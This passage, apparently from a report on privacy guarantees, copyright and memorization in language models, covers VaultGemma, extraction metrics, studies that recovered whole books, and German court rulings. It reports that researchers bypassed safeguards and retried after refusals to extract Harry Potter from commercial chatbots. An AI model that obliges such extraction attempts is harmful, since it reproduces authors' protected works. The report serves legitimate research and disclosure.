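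The term Nδ is a second obstacle, because DP-SGD in practice has a δ above zero. With 200,000 works, keeping the total risk to 10⁻⁹ requires a δ below 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, however careful the user is.

Smaller datasets and stronger privacy reduce the risk considerably. With 20,000 works, ε = 2 and a negligible δ, a β of 10⁻⁹ gives a risk of about 0.00015, and even 10⁻⁶ gives about 0.15. Multiplying by N is also pessimistic, as Cohen points out, because it assumes every work in the dataset is equally likely to turn up in whatever the user makes. A photorealistic picture of a bird will never resemble the Cat in the Hat. If only 100 works in the dataset shared any ideas with the wedding toast, a β of 10⁻⁶ would give a risk of about 1.5% at ε = 5. Cohen offers this as a likely improvement but has not proved it.

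### More than one copy

If ten items in the dataset come from the same work, the dataset is not golden and scrubbing removes all ten. The definition of differential privacy covers the removal of only one item, but it can be applied ten times in a row, which gives a result called group privacy. Each removal multiplies the bound by e^ε, so ten copies turn ε into 10ε. At ε = 5, the factor rises from 148 to about 5 × 10²¹. δ also grows, to δ × (1 + e^ε + … + e^9ε). As the group grows, the bound on the probability of copying soon exceeds 1. The model may still not copy the work, but the theorem no longer gives a reason to think so.

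The copies need not look alike. Elkin-Koren and colleagues give the example of the dispute between the photographer Lynn Goldsmith and Andy Warhol. Goldsmith had authorized one illustration based on her photograph of the singer Prince, and Warhol made 16 works from the photograph. A dataset could contain all 16 works but not the photograph, and a model trained on it could still reproduce what was original in the photograph. In Cohen's terms, 16 items stem from one protected work, so the bound has to use 16ε.

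Whoever builds a golden dataset must therefore judge whether any two items share a protected ancestor, which may not be in the dataset. Cohen thinks this is feasible but expensive for tens of thousands of items, perhaps by commissioning new works or buying data from sellers who record what each item derives from. Cohen calls the task "hopeless" for a dataset large enough to pre-train a large model. If a few items are misjudged, the guarantee still holds for each work that meets the condition.

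### VaultGemma

Google has tried private training at a much larger scale, without golden data. In September 2025 it released VaultGemma, a model with one billion weights, then the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) gives the model's guarantee as ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Google trained it on the same 13 trillion tokens as the earlier Gemma 2 models.

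The guarantee applies to a *sequence* of 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 words. Google's software split long documents across several sequences and packed short ones together. It could also draw the same document up to seven times, and the repeats count as separate items under the guarantee.

This guarantee strongly protects a short poem that occurs in only one sequence. Training on the poem can raise the probability of any outcome to at most 7.4 times what it would otherwise be, plus about one in ten billion. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in the announcement *VaultGemma* that the model essentially does not know a fact that only one sequence contains, but can generally supply a fact that many sequences contain.

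A novel of 100,000 words fills about 130 sequences. Removing it takes 130 applications of the definition, and the factor becomes e²⁶⁰, a number with 113 digits. The δ terms alone pass 1 at the thirteenth sequence, after about 10,000 words, and from there on the published figures do not limit the probability of any outcome. Calculating directly from the noise settings could give a tighter limit for groups of sequences, but Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues state the guarantee for a single sequence.

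Even so, the guarantee limits word-for-word copying of passages. Suppose a 50-token passage from the novel occurs nowhere else, and the software drew the book seven times. About seven sequences then contain the passage, ε becomes 14 and the δ terms add up to about 0.00002. A model trained without those sequences would almost never produce the exact passage, so the probability that VaultGemma produces it is at most about 0.00002. The guarantee sets no comparable limit on a story that borrows the novel's characters and plot, because those appear throughout all 130 sequences.

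Limited testing is consistent with this. Google prompted the model with 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and looked for the next 50 in its output. It found no match, even allowing for differences of up to 10%. Every earlier Gemma model that Google compared reproduced some of its training text in the same kind of test.

### What private training costs

VaultGemma is much weaker than an ordinary model of its size. Its developers compared it with its non-private counterpart, Gemma 3 1B, and with the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The scores below are percentages.

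| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and McKenna summarize the gap as roughly five years of progress. The loss is largest on trivia, where the answers are individual facts.

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of correct claims in encyclopedia articles written by several models. On science topics, VaultGemma, the private model, scored 39.5% and Gemma 3 scored 50.4%. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although OpenAI trained it before the Wikipedia articles behind the test existed. VaultGemma scored about the same as GPT-2 even though it had very probably trained on those articles.

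The same researchers also taught a small model invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Without differential privacy, the model learned a fact that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε of 13 or less, it failed to learn facts that appeared 60 times per pass. These thresholds apply to a tiny dataset, where the noise is large compared with the signal. VaultGemma knows some facts despite a much stricter ε, because it trained on batches of about 518,000 sequences, which average out the noise.

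Large batches take a lot of computing, which is one reason private models stay small. VaultGemma's design follows *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which works out how to divide a fixed amount of computing among model size, batch size and training steps. For private training, the best choice is a much smaller model and much larger batches than a developer would otherwise use.

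Model size is also a problem. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (Wang, Bu and Zhang, 2026) shows that the random noise grows with the width of a network's layers while the learning signal does not. Under the usual rules for scaling updates, the signal's share of each update falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the width, so quadrupling the width halves it. The paper also presents a way to carry settings from small private models over to larger ones, which saves tuning, and tests it on models up to GPT-2. VaultGemma was still the only privately pre-trained model in the comparison that Ramesh and colleagues published in September 2026.

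Cohen considers fine-tuning more promising than pre-training because it needs less data, and believes that tens of thousands of items can be enough for good results. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, on some 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 355 on science and AI that were too new to be in its original training data. On articles about recent AI products, 32.9% of the original model's claims were correct. Fine-tuning without privacy raised this to 37.7%. Private fine-tuning raised it to 33.8% with ε = 16 and lowered it to 31.6% with ε = 8. The private models kept what they had learned in pre-training. So a developer could use private fine-tuning to teach a style or a format, but it may not teach new facts.

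Private fine-tuning also does nothing about works the model memorized earlier, as Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn. Under Cohen's definition, the pre-trained model becomes part of the training method, so it is present in every imagined clean room. If it can recite a novel, a careful user might copy the novel even in the clean room, and would then not count as blameless. The theorem would still be true, but it would protect fewer people.

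### Does learning require memorization?

Better engineering might recover some of the missing facts, but *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a reason to think that part of the loss is unavoidable.

Feldman studied classifiers, programs that label each input, for example by naming the object in a photograph. A class like "bird" contains many subgroups, such as different species seen close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few subgroups are common and many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail. Some subgroups will therefore appear exactly once in a dataset.

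Learning the label of such a single example doesn't help if its subgroup will never be seen again. If the subgroup makes up about one in n of all cases, learning the label will probably improve the classifier's answers for the whole subgroup. The algorithm can't tell from one example which kind it has. Because there are many subgroups of the useful kind, and together they matter, the best policy is to learn the label of every such example, including those that won't help.

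"Memorize" has a narrower meaning here than in talk of copied text. For Feldman, an algorithm memorizes the label of an example if it predicts that label correctly when the example is in the training data, and probably would not if the example were missing. The amount of memorization is the difference between the two probabilities:

mem = Pr[correct, trained with the example] − Pr[correct, trained without it]

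Differential privacy limits this difference. If a classifier trained without the example would guess a label with probability 0.1, training with the example can raise that probability to at most 0.27 at ε = 1 and a negligible δ.

Feldman also calculated how much this reduces accuracy. He considered 50,000 subgroups whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. In a sample of 50,000, about 17% of the examples are the only one from their subgroup. For a task with ten classes, the best possible error rate is about 15%, and an algorithm that fails to fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher. The extra errors fall mostly on rare groups. Early private classifiers showed a similar loss of accuracy. One reached 82.7% on photographs of house numbers, where the same model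 without privacy reached 92.8%.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to language models. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, notes that it is unclear how far such theoretical settings generalize to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends Feldman's argument by suggesting that memorizing rare cases also helps a model combine rare features in new ways. Neither result is about reproducing sentences. A model could learn from a single page that a certain village has a Norman church and forget every phrase on the page, which would be the right outcome under copyright law. Differential privacy can't separate the fact from the wording, because it limits the influence of the page as a whole. Feldman's argument therefore counts against DP as a copyright tool, but it doesn't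 justify storing the wording.

### Can copyright be reduced to privacy?

Elkin-Koren and colleagues make the same complaint from the legal side. They discuss NAF and DP together as *algorithmic stability*, meaning that the result hardly changes when one item is removed. Copyright law often permits, and even encourages, a new work to change a great deal because of an old one. They give three situations:

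- The old work is out of copyright.
- The new work takes only unprotected elements. A court let CBS draw heavily on Jay Robert Nash's books about the gangster John Dillinger, because Nash's theories and evidence were facts. Universal was likewise free to use the outline of Anne Nichols's play about a quarrel between a Jewish and an Irish father.
- The new work takes protected expression lawfully. The rap group 2 Live Crew copied significant parts of the song "Oh, Pretty Woman", and the Supreme Court accepted the result as a parody.

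A stable method would suppress the influence of a single source in all of these cases. Stability also misses unlawful copying when a work's expression reaches the model through other items, as in the Warhol example. Elkin-Koren and colleagues conclude that courts would undermine the purposes of copyright if they adopted stability as the test for infringement.

A repair that compares the model with one that has learned the permitted parts of each work causes a problem under NAF, because the protected model must stay close to all of its comparison models at once. Suppose the comparison model for work A has learned A's permitted ideas, but the one for work B has not. A lawful text based on those ideas will be very unlikely under B's comparison model, so the protected model must make it unlikely too.

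Cohen agrees with nearly all of this, but denies having proposed to replace copyright law with a formula. A mathematical condition that is sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient can't support a legal conclusion either way, so a designer has to choose which error to make, and Cohen chooses strictness. The golden condition is meant to remove the lenient errors by requiring somebody to find the parodies, excerpts and adaptations before training. The resulting condition is sufficient to prevent copying by blameless users, but failing to meet it doesn't prove that anyone did anything wrong.

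This answers the legal objection, since Cohen doesn't ask a court to treat an unstable model as an infringing one. The objection about what the model is allowed to learn remains. If only one book contained Nash's facts about Dillinger, they would be as hard for a private model to learn as Nash's sentences, and VaultGemma's trivia scores show how much this can hurt performance.

One alternative could be to let an output depend on a work as long as the system credits it. *Counterfactual credit attribution*, a relaxed form of DP, requires that when a system does not credit a document, its output be distributed almost as if the document had been absent. Cohen and Zhang (2026), in *Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models*, studied this requirement for documents that a model consults while answering, such as those in a search database. They found that meeting it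 for each token does not guarantee meeting it for the whole text.

Their counterexample needs only two tokens, a and b. With or without the document, the system rarely starts with a and otherwise starts with b. After b, it always writes a, and credits the document if it has it. After a, it always writes b if it doesn't have the document. If it does, it writes b without credit half the time, and otherwise writes a with credit. Each step alone satisfies the condition perfectly, but the complete text does not. The condition requires uncredited texts to be distributed almost alike with and without the document. With the document, the only uncredited text is "ab", while without it the system almost always writes "ba". If the opening a is rare enough, the condition fails for any ε and any δ below 1.

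Cohen and Zhang also showed that adding correct credits to an existing model from the outside can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the length of the text. Ordinary differential privacy avoids this problem for whole texts, which is a considerable advantage.

### Can users know that they are blameless?

A developer can measure ε and δ and can at least try to make a dataset golden, but nobody can measure β. Cohen admits that blamelessness is "not checkable, not even by the user", and defends the assumption mainly with personal conviction: "I can't shake the belief that I could do it." People encounter protected works every day and still write things of their own, so using a model that has never seen a given work shouldn't make them start copying it.

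That is plausible for most people most of the time, but the theorem needs extremely small probabilities. An experiment would need about three million attempts without a single copy to show, with 95% confidence, that someone's rate of copying is below one in a million. The wedding toast at ε = 5 needs a rate of 3.4 × 10⁻⁹, which would take nearly 900 million attempts to show. Each attempt would have to use a model trained without the work in question, and someone would have to compare the result with every protected work outside the dataset. The rarity of lawsuits is also weak evidence, because most unconscious copying of obscure works probably goes unnoticed.

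George Harrison unconsciously copied "He's So Fine" when he wrote "My Sweet Lord". If he had written it with the help of a model that had never processed "He's So Fine", the songs might well have been just as similar. He would then have been blameworthy under Cohen's definition, while sincerely believing he was not. One case can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a person's own sense of having been careful is poor evidence that they were.

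This is also where the imagined clean room differs most from a real one. Phoenix's programmers had never read IBM's code, but Cohen's room keeps the work only from the model, and the user may have memorized it. Requiring that the user has never encountered the work either would make the premise much safer, but for famous works it would exclude almost everyone, and those works are the most likely to appear many times in training data.

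Read literally, the definition is also stricter than it needs to be, because it requires a blameless user to stay below β whatever outside information they have. An editor who asks a model to correct the spelling in every manuscript that arrives would produce a near-copy in the clean room if a manuscript happened to be a protected novel. The editor therefore counts as blameworthy even when every manuscript they actually receive is original. The same applies to anyone who routinely uses a model to translate or polish texts supplied by others.

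This part can be repaired. The proof compares the real model with the clean-room model given the same outside information, so it would still hold if blamelessness were required only for the information the user actually has. The editor would then be protected on ordinary days but responsible when a copied manuscript came in. But the editor may have no way of recognizing that manuscript, so this version doesn't make blamelessness any easier to check. Cohen's proposal for deciding who should pay for infringement avoids the question and depends instead on how often the copied work appears in the training data.

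## Measuring how much of a work a model has memorized

Most developers train neither on golden datasets nor with differential privacy, so there is no proven limit on how much training data their models can reproduce. But anyone who has the text of a work can test how much of it a finished model reproduces.

### The standard test

The usual test takes 100 tokens of training text, about 75 words, and works as follows:

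1. Split the text into a prefix of 50 tokens and a target of 50 tokens.
2. Give the model the prefix as its prompt.
3. Let the model write 50 tokens, always taking the most probable next token (greedy decoding).
4. Count a success only if all 50 tokens match the target.

Researchers call it *discoverable extraction* when a model is given a prefix from its training data and reproduces the text that follows. They mostly test models that only continue text, because a chatbot may reply to the prefix instead. Developers often publish the success rate on a sample of training data when they release a model, as Google did for VaultGemma.

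Success on this test is good evidence of memorization, because a model will hardly ever produce 50 particular tokens by luck. A low success rate is much weaker evidence that the model has memorized little, because the test makes only one attempt per passage and rejects a copy with a single changed comma, and the published rate averages over passages from a huge number of documents.

### More than one attempt

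Most chatbots choose tokens partly at random instead of by greedy decoding, which always takes the top-ranked token. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of memorized text that a single greedy attempt can miss. Pythia 12B, an open model with 12 billion weights, ranked the correct token first for the first 36 tokens of a target but second at the next position. Greedy decoding therefore chose a different token there, and the rest of the output diverged from the target. With random sampling, the model writes the entire target in 16.2% of attempts.

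Hayes and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no result with the probability of the target:

p_z = Pr(z₅₁ | z₁…z₅₀) × Pr(z₅₂ | z₁…z₅₁) × … × Pr(z₁₀₀ | z₁…z₉₉)

Anyone who has the weights can calculate this number without generating any text. The tester runs all 100 tokens through the model once, reads the probabilities of the 50 target tokens and multiplies them together. This takes no more computation than the standard test. The result depends on the sampling rule. Most of the studies described here use *top-k* sampling with k = 40, which allows only the 40 most probable tokens at each step and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1.

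The number of samples n needed for the target to appear at least once with probability p is then

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z)

Suppose p_z is 0.01. The target then appears once in 100 attempts on average, and 459 samples give a 99% chance of producing it at least once, since log(0.01) / log(0.99) is 458.2. If the target is 50 tokens long, a p_z of 0.01 requires a geometric mean probability of about 0.91 per token. The total surprisal is 6.6 bits, compared with Vijayavallabh's median of about 230 bits for protected text.

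Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron, which were in Pythia's training data. The standard test extracted 1.3% of them from the version of Pythia with 2.8 billion weights, and with unlimited sampling the figure was 9.04%. For the version with 12 billion weights, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%.

The greedy rate can also overstate what users will see. For the smaller model, a user needs more than 17 samples per email for an even chance of extracting as many emails as the greedy test does. Comparing models by greedy rate can also rank them wrongly. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a similar model trained on the same data, but more of the emails could be extracted from GPT-Neo at every number of samples. A developer who compares two training methods by their greedy rates could therefore choose the worse one.

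### Two hundred books

A copyright claim concerns a particular work, and an average over random passages gives little information about any one work. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured memorization one book at a time in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They took 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta used to train its Llama models. They drew 100 at random and chose the rest by hand, including bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who had sued Meta.

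They tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download: several sizes and generations of Llama and Pythia, Google's Gemma 2, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, a DeepSeek model, and Phi 4, which Microsoft did not train on whole copyrighted books.

For each book, they calculated the probability of the first target, moved ten characters forward and repeated this to the end. *The Great Gatsby* gives about 27,000 overlapping passages. The overlap helps because outsiders usually don't know where the training software cut the book into pieces, and a model may continue well from one starting point and badly from another. A passage counts as extracted if its target has a probability of at least 0.1%, or one attempt in 1,000. *Coverage* is the share of the book's characters that fall inside at least one extracted target.

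In random passages from Books3, the rate for Llama 3.1 70B was about 0.6%, and its coverage of most of the 200 books was below 2%. But the model had memorized nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*, and its coverage of the first Harry Potter book was 96.3%. The next table uses two stricter thresholds and adds *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

| Model | Harry Potter, probability ≥ 1% | Harry Potter, ≥ 50% | *Sandman Slim*, ≥ 1% | *Sandman Slim*, ≥ 50% |
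|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

Larger models generally memorized more, but the two Llama models differ greatly on Harry Potter despite being nearly the same size. Newer generations of Llama usually memorized more than older ones of the same size. Memorization also varied by developer. Coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* was 49.1% for Llama 3.1 70B, 3.9% for DeepSeek's model and 5.8% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, all of similar size. DeepSeek and Alibaba may not have trained on the whole book, but similar gaps appeared for Harry Potter, which they very probably did use, so the training method must also matter. The study does not identify which choices made the difference.

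Coverage measures what is in the weights, but it doesn't show that anyone could extract the book, because the tester has to supply at least half of the text as prefixes. Cooper and colleagues therefore also tried to recover a whole book from Llama 3.1 70B. They gave the model only "Mr. and Mrs. D", from the opening line of Harry Potter, and then fed its own output back as the next prompt. They used beam search, keeping the eight most promising continuations at each step instead of one. If the model stopped at the end of a chapter, the program replaced the stop with the next chapter heading.

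The result was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, scoring 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers call this an extreme case. All 14 models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures may not hold for current models, but the trend within the Llama family gives no reason to expect newer models to memorize less.

### Copies with small changes

The books study counted only exact matches. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) also counts a text as a copy if inserting, deleting or replacing at most five tokens in total turns it into the target. The near-verbatim probability is the total probability of all such texts.

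Nobody can add these up one by one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than a trillion ways to replace just two of the 50. Estimating the total by sampling takes about 100,000 samples per passage when the probability is near 0.1%. The researchers instead adapted beam search:

1. Start with the prefix and extend it by each of the 40 tokens that the sampling rule allows.
2. Discard every partial text that can no longer finish within five edits of the target.
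3. Keep the 20 most probable of those that remain, and extend each of them again.
4. At the fiftieth token, keep everything that is still within five edits, which is at most 800 texts, and add up their probabilities.

The total is a lower bound, because some of the texts the search discarded might also have ended close to the target. Computing it takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples. The bound is usually useful for memorized text. A continuation with a probability of at least 0.1% can depart from the model's first choice at most nine times in its 50 tokens, so the search has to cover only a narrow range of texts.

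The researchers ran the search on 13,390 passages of *The Great Gatsby*, which is out of copyright, and on samples of Wikipedia articles and Enron emails. The table gives the share of training-data passages that each of three methods extracted. The last two columns count a passage as extracted if its probability is at least 0.1%.

| Model and text | Standard test | Exact match | Near-verbatim match |
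|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, *The Great Gatsby* | 0.47% | 1.21% | 1.8% |
| Llama 2 13B, *The Great Gatsby* | 0.79% | 2.46% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B, *The Great Gatsby* | 7.24% | 20.91% | 32.3% |
| OLMo 2 13B, Wikipedia | 0.33% | 1.02% | 1.88% |
| OLMo 2 32B, Wikipedia | 0.61% | 1.61% | 2.57% |
| Pythia 12B, Enron emails | 3.84% | 6.52% | 7.80% |

Llama 2 70B has ten times as many weights as Llama 2 7B and yielded eighteen times as many extracted *Gatsby* passages, 4,324 compared with 240. The number that only the near-verbatim method finds rises from 76 to 1,606. Size matters less for some texts, such as Virginia Woolf's *Orlando*, for which the exact-match figure was only 0.31% even in the 70B model.

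Of those 1,606 passages, 1,289 had zero probability of being reproduced exactly, which happens when even one token of the target falls outside the 40 that the sampling rule allows. But for some of these passages, the probability of near-verbatim reproduction was above 0.85. The differences were often trivial, such as a space after the dash in "money—that". A test that counted only exact matches would miss these passages, even though the model reproduces them almost verbatim in most attempts.

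For some personal data, such as phone numbers, an exact match is the right test, because a number with one wrong digit usually discloses nothing.

### Chance, boilerplate and quotation

A good model can guess the end of an ordinary sentence, so a short match may have nothing to do with memorization.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 from articles dated after training ended. With greedy decoding and ten-token targets, the model exactly completed 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the others. So about 24% of the apparent extraction could be due to ordinary predictability rather than memorization. With 50-token targets, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the latter comes from one article whose text turned out to be older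 than its date.

They turned this comparison into a formal test. The tester collects N control passages that resemble the suspect passage s but were not in the training data, scores all of them in the same way, and calculates

p̂(s) = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

The tester claims memorization only if p̂ is at or below a false-positive rate chosen in advance. With 5,000 controls, that rate cannot be lower than one in 5,001. The test is closely related to membership inference, and it depends on the controls being a fair match.

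Controls also guard against prompts that contain the answer. A model told to repeat a text does so equally well whether or not the text was in its training data, so the controls score as high as the suspect passage, and the tester cannot conclude that the model memorized the passage. More elaborate prompts can fail in the same way. An earlier method searched for a short, odd-looking prompt that made a model output a chosen sentence, and it worked on a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. Cooper and colleagues got it to work just as well on a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model they used was trained.

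For single books, the control was a later book by the same author, and its highest-scoring passage set the threshold. With Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds lay between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, far below the 0.1% used in the books study. That study's controls also suggest that 0.1% is very cautious. In novels published after Llama 3.1's training, the only 50-token targets with a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ or higher were copyright notices and popular quotations.

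By the new thresholds, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*. With 100,000 samples per passage, the model would reproduce only 12.3% of the book word for word, or 18.7% allowing for small changes. Generating a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ samples, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand samples a second.

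The 68.5% figure is based on a looser definition of "memorized" than Cooper and Grimmelmann's, which requires that someone could reconstruct a near-exact copy. A probability of 10⁻²¹ is strong evidence that the model learned something from the passage, but a person without the book could hardly recover the words by sampling. The smaller figures are therefore better evidence that the weights hold a copy, although a search method such as beam search can sometimes recover a passage that sampling would almost never produce.

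With boilerplate and quotations, the model has memorized the words but may have learned them from another source. Cooper and colleagues' book test on Phi 4 flagged four short passages of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, all widely copied quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. In the near-verbatim study, five Wikipedia articles created after training ended appeared to be extractable, but all five repeated older text. One, about a provincial board in the Philippines, used a template found on about 80 earlier pages.

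When a model recites a passage from a book, it matters whether the book took the passage from another source or is itself widely quoted. Reciting the Bible verses in Coates's book is no evidence that a model trained on the book, and Coates has no copyright in the verses. But several models from different companies had memorized the same two passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. Many websites quote those passages, so a model could have learned them without its developer using a copy of the novel, but the words are still Morrison's.

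### What a failed extraction means

A passage that clears a well-chosen threshold is in the weights, but one that does not may be there too, because the result depends on the prompt, the sampling rule and the definition of a match. With the same Llama 3.1 70B weights, coverage of *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. Some sections of Coates's book, however, stayed below the threshold at every prefix length up to 800 tokens, and coverage of a 2025 novel used as a control stayed at zero apart from its copyright notice.

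Extraction rates are lower bounds on memorization. The formal test limits how often a tester wrongly claims memorization, but not how often the tester misses it.

The calculation can still support a narrow negative claim. For a given prefix and sampling rule, it gives the exact probability that the model will produce the target verbatim. A developer could run it for every position in a novel and, if the results were low enough, truthfully state that a user who supplies any 50 tokens of the book will get the next 50 word for word less than once in a million attempts. That claim would not cover other prompts or copies with a changed comma. The near-verbatim search also gives an upper bound, but Cooper and colleagues found it too loose to be informative in most cases.

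All these calculations need the probabilities that the model gives to individual tokens. When a company keeps its weights private, outsiders usually have to prompt the model and compare its answers with the book, as Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues did with commercial systems in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026).

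## Reproduction by commercial systems, in tests and in court

Ahmed and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 between mid-August and mid-September 2025. Commercial systems like these have refusals and filters, unlike the open models in the earlier book studies.

### Asking for a whole book

The researchers gave each system the first sentence or two of a book and asked it to continue word for word. If the answer roughly matched the book, they kept asking the system to go on until it refused, it wrote something like "THE END", or they reached a limit on the number of requests. They supplied no further text from the book.

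A book-length output rarely matches perfectly, so they scored it by *near-verbatim recall*, the share of the book that the output contains in long, nearly unbroken stretches:

1. Find the runs of words that are identical in the book and the output and come in the same order.
2. Join neighbouring runs if no more than two words separate them, then discard anything shorter than 20 words.
3. Join the remaining stretches if no more than ten words separate them, then discard anything shorter than 100 words.
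4. Divide the number of matching words that are left by the number of words in the book.

The score excludes words inside the gaps and text that comes out of order, so it tends to understate the copying. A match of a hundred words, or about 130 tokens, is more than twice as long as the target in the standard test and is practically never due to chance. The researchers could therefore infer that a passage was in the training data without seeing any company's records.

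They recovered the most text from the first Harry Potter book:

| System | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage (words) | Requests to continue | Cost of those requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | 31 | $1.37 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 began reproducing text when simply asked, while the researchers had to bypass safeguards on the other two. The researchers adjusted the settings separately for each system and mostly report a single run per book, so the table doesn't show which systems have memorized more.

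Harry Potter is also far from typical. The researchers tested eleven books under US copyright, and most of these experiments recovered 10% or less of the text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced nearly all of one other protected book, *1984*, and of two that are out of copyright, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Most of the books were chosen because Llama 3.1 70B had memorized them heavily, so an average novel would presumably yield less. But a low percentage of a long book can be a lot of text. Grok 3 reproduced 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, which is about 3,700 words. None of the four systems continued the opening of Courtney Milan's *The Duchess War*, or of a control novel published in July 2025, closely enough for the test to proceed.

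GPT-4.1 refused to continue at the end of the first chapter. The researchers recovered more text when they restarted at each chapter and retried after refusals, so the 4% figure depends on the model's refusals as well as on what its weights store.

Some outputs scored zero for near-verbatim extraction but still followed the book closely. GPT-4.1's continuation of *A Game of Thrones* contained no extracted text, but in it Ser Waymar, the young knight from the prologue, faces the same pale enemies in the same snowy wood and dies there. All four systems wrote thousands of words that reused the original's characters, plot and themes, though the researchers didn't measure how common this was. A near-verbatim score can't detect such text, but a court comparing it with the novel for substantial similarity might well object to it.

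Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about their results on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. The procedure still worked on some of the systems at the end of that period. Newer models have since replaced all four that were tested, and companies can change their filters at any time, so the figures apply only to how the systems behaved during a few weeks in 2025.

### Copying that nobody asked for

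*Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) studied how often chatbots give ordinary users copied text, which extraction tests don't show. The researchers gave chatbots everyday tasks, such as writing a letter or a tutorial, and measured how much of each answer consisted of strings of at least 50 characters that also appear on the internet. These strings made up as much as 15% of the models' text. Explanatory writing overlapped more than creative writing, and human answers to the same tasks overlapped far less. In the worst cases, the whole answer already existed online. Prompts that discouraged copying lowered the average overlap but didn't remove the worst cases.

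Fifty characters is only eight to ten words, so much of this overlap is probably stock phrasing that nobody owns, and the 15% is not a rate of infringement. A developer who promises no copying therefore has to say how long a match must be before it counts. The rare bad cases are harder to dismiss, because if one answer in a million contained a protected passage, a service giving a billion answers a day would produce a thousand such answers daily.

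Many chatbots search the web and write their answers from the pages they find, so a copied passage may not come from the model's weights. Anyone using an output as proof of memorization has to rule out retrieval first. Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news sites, has sued Google over answers that Gemini gave in this way, and over the training of the underlying models. *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, reports the court's adviser's view that retrieving and reusing press articles infringes publishers' rights in some circumstances.

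### The Munich rulings

The Munich Regional Court was the first in the EU to decide what such outputs show about the model. GEMA, the German collecting society for musical works, had sued OpenAI over song lyrics. On 11 November 2025 the court ruled that the model had memorized the lyrics and that their fixation in the model was itself a reproduction under copyright law. Outputting essential parts of the lyrics in response to simple prompts was a further reproduction, according to the law firm summary Osborne Clarke's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* (2025). OpenAI appealed.

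In *Copyright in Formaldehyde*, a post on Wolters Kluwer's copyright blog, a critic objected that the evidence concerned only what users could induce ChatGPT to output, and that the court had assumed the rest. The court did have to infer what the weights contain, but the inference is good if the outputs are long and exact and the prompts don't supply the words. Cooper and colleagues made the same inference with open models, where they could calculate the probabilities and compare them with controls.

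The second Munich case is harder. Suno, a US company, offers a program that turns short prompts into songs. GEMA sued it over six compositions, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", and the same chamber ruled largely in GEMA's favour on 31 July 2026. According to the legal publication Conventus Law, GEMA's prompts contained the lyrics, the title and a style, but nothing about melody, harmony or rhythm. GEMA entered each prompt between 4 and 176 times.

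Suno said that its weights held only learned patterns and could not store even 1% of the training data. The court answered that GEMA had never claimed that the model stored everything, only these six works, and that models are more likely to retain works that appear often in the training data. It then reasoned from the outputs:

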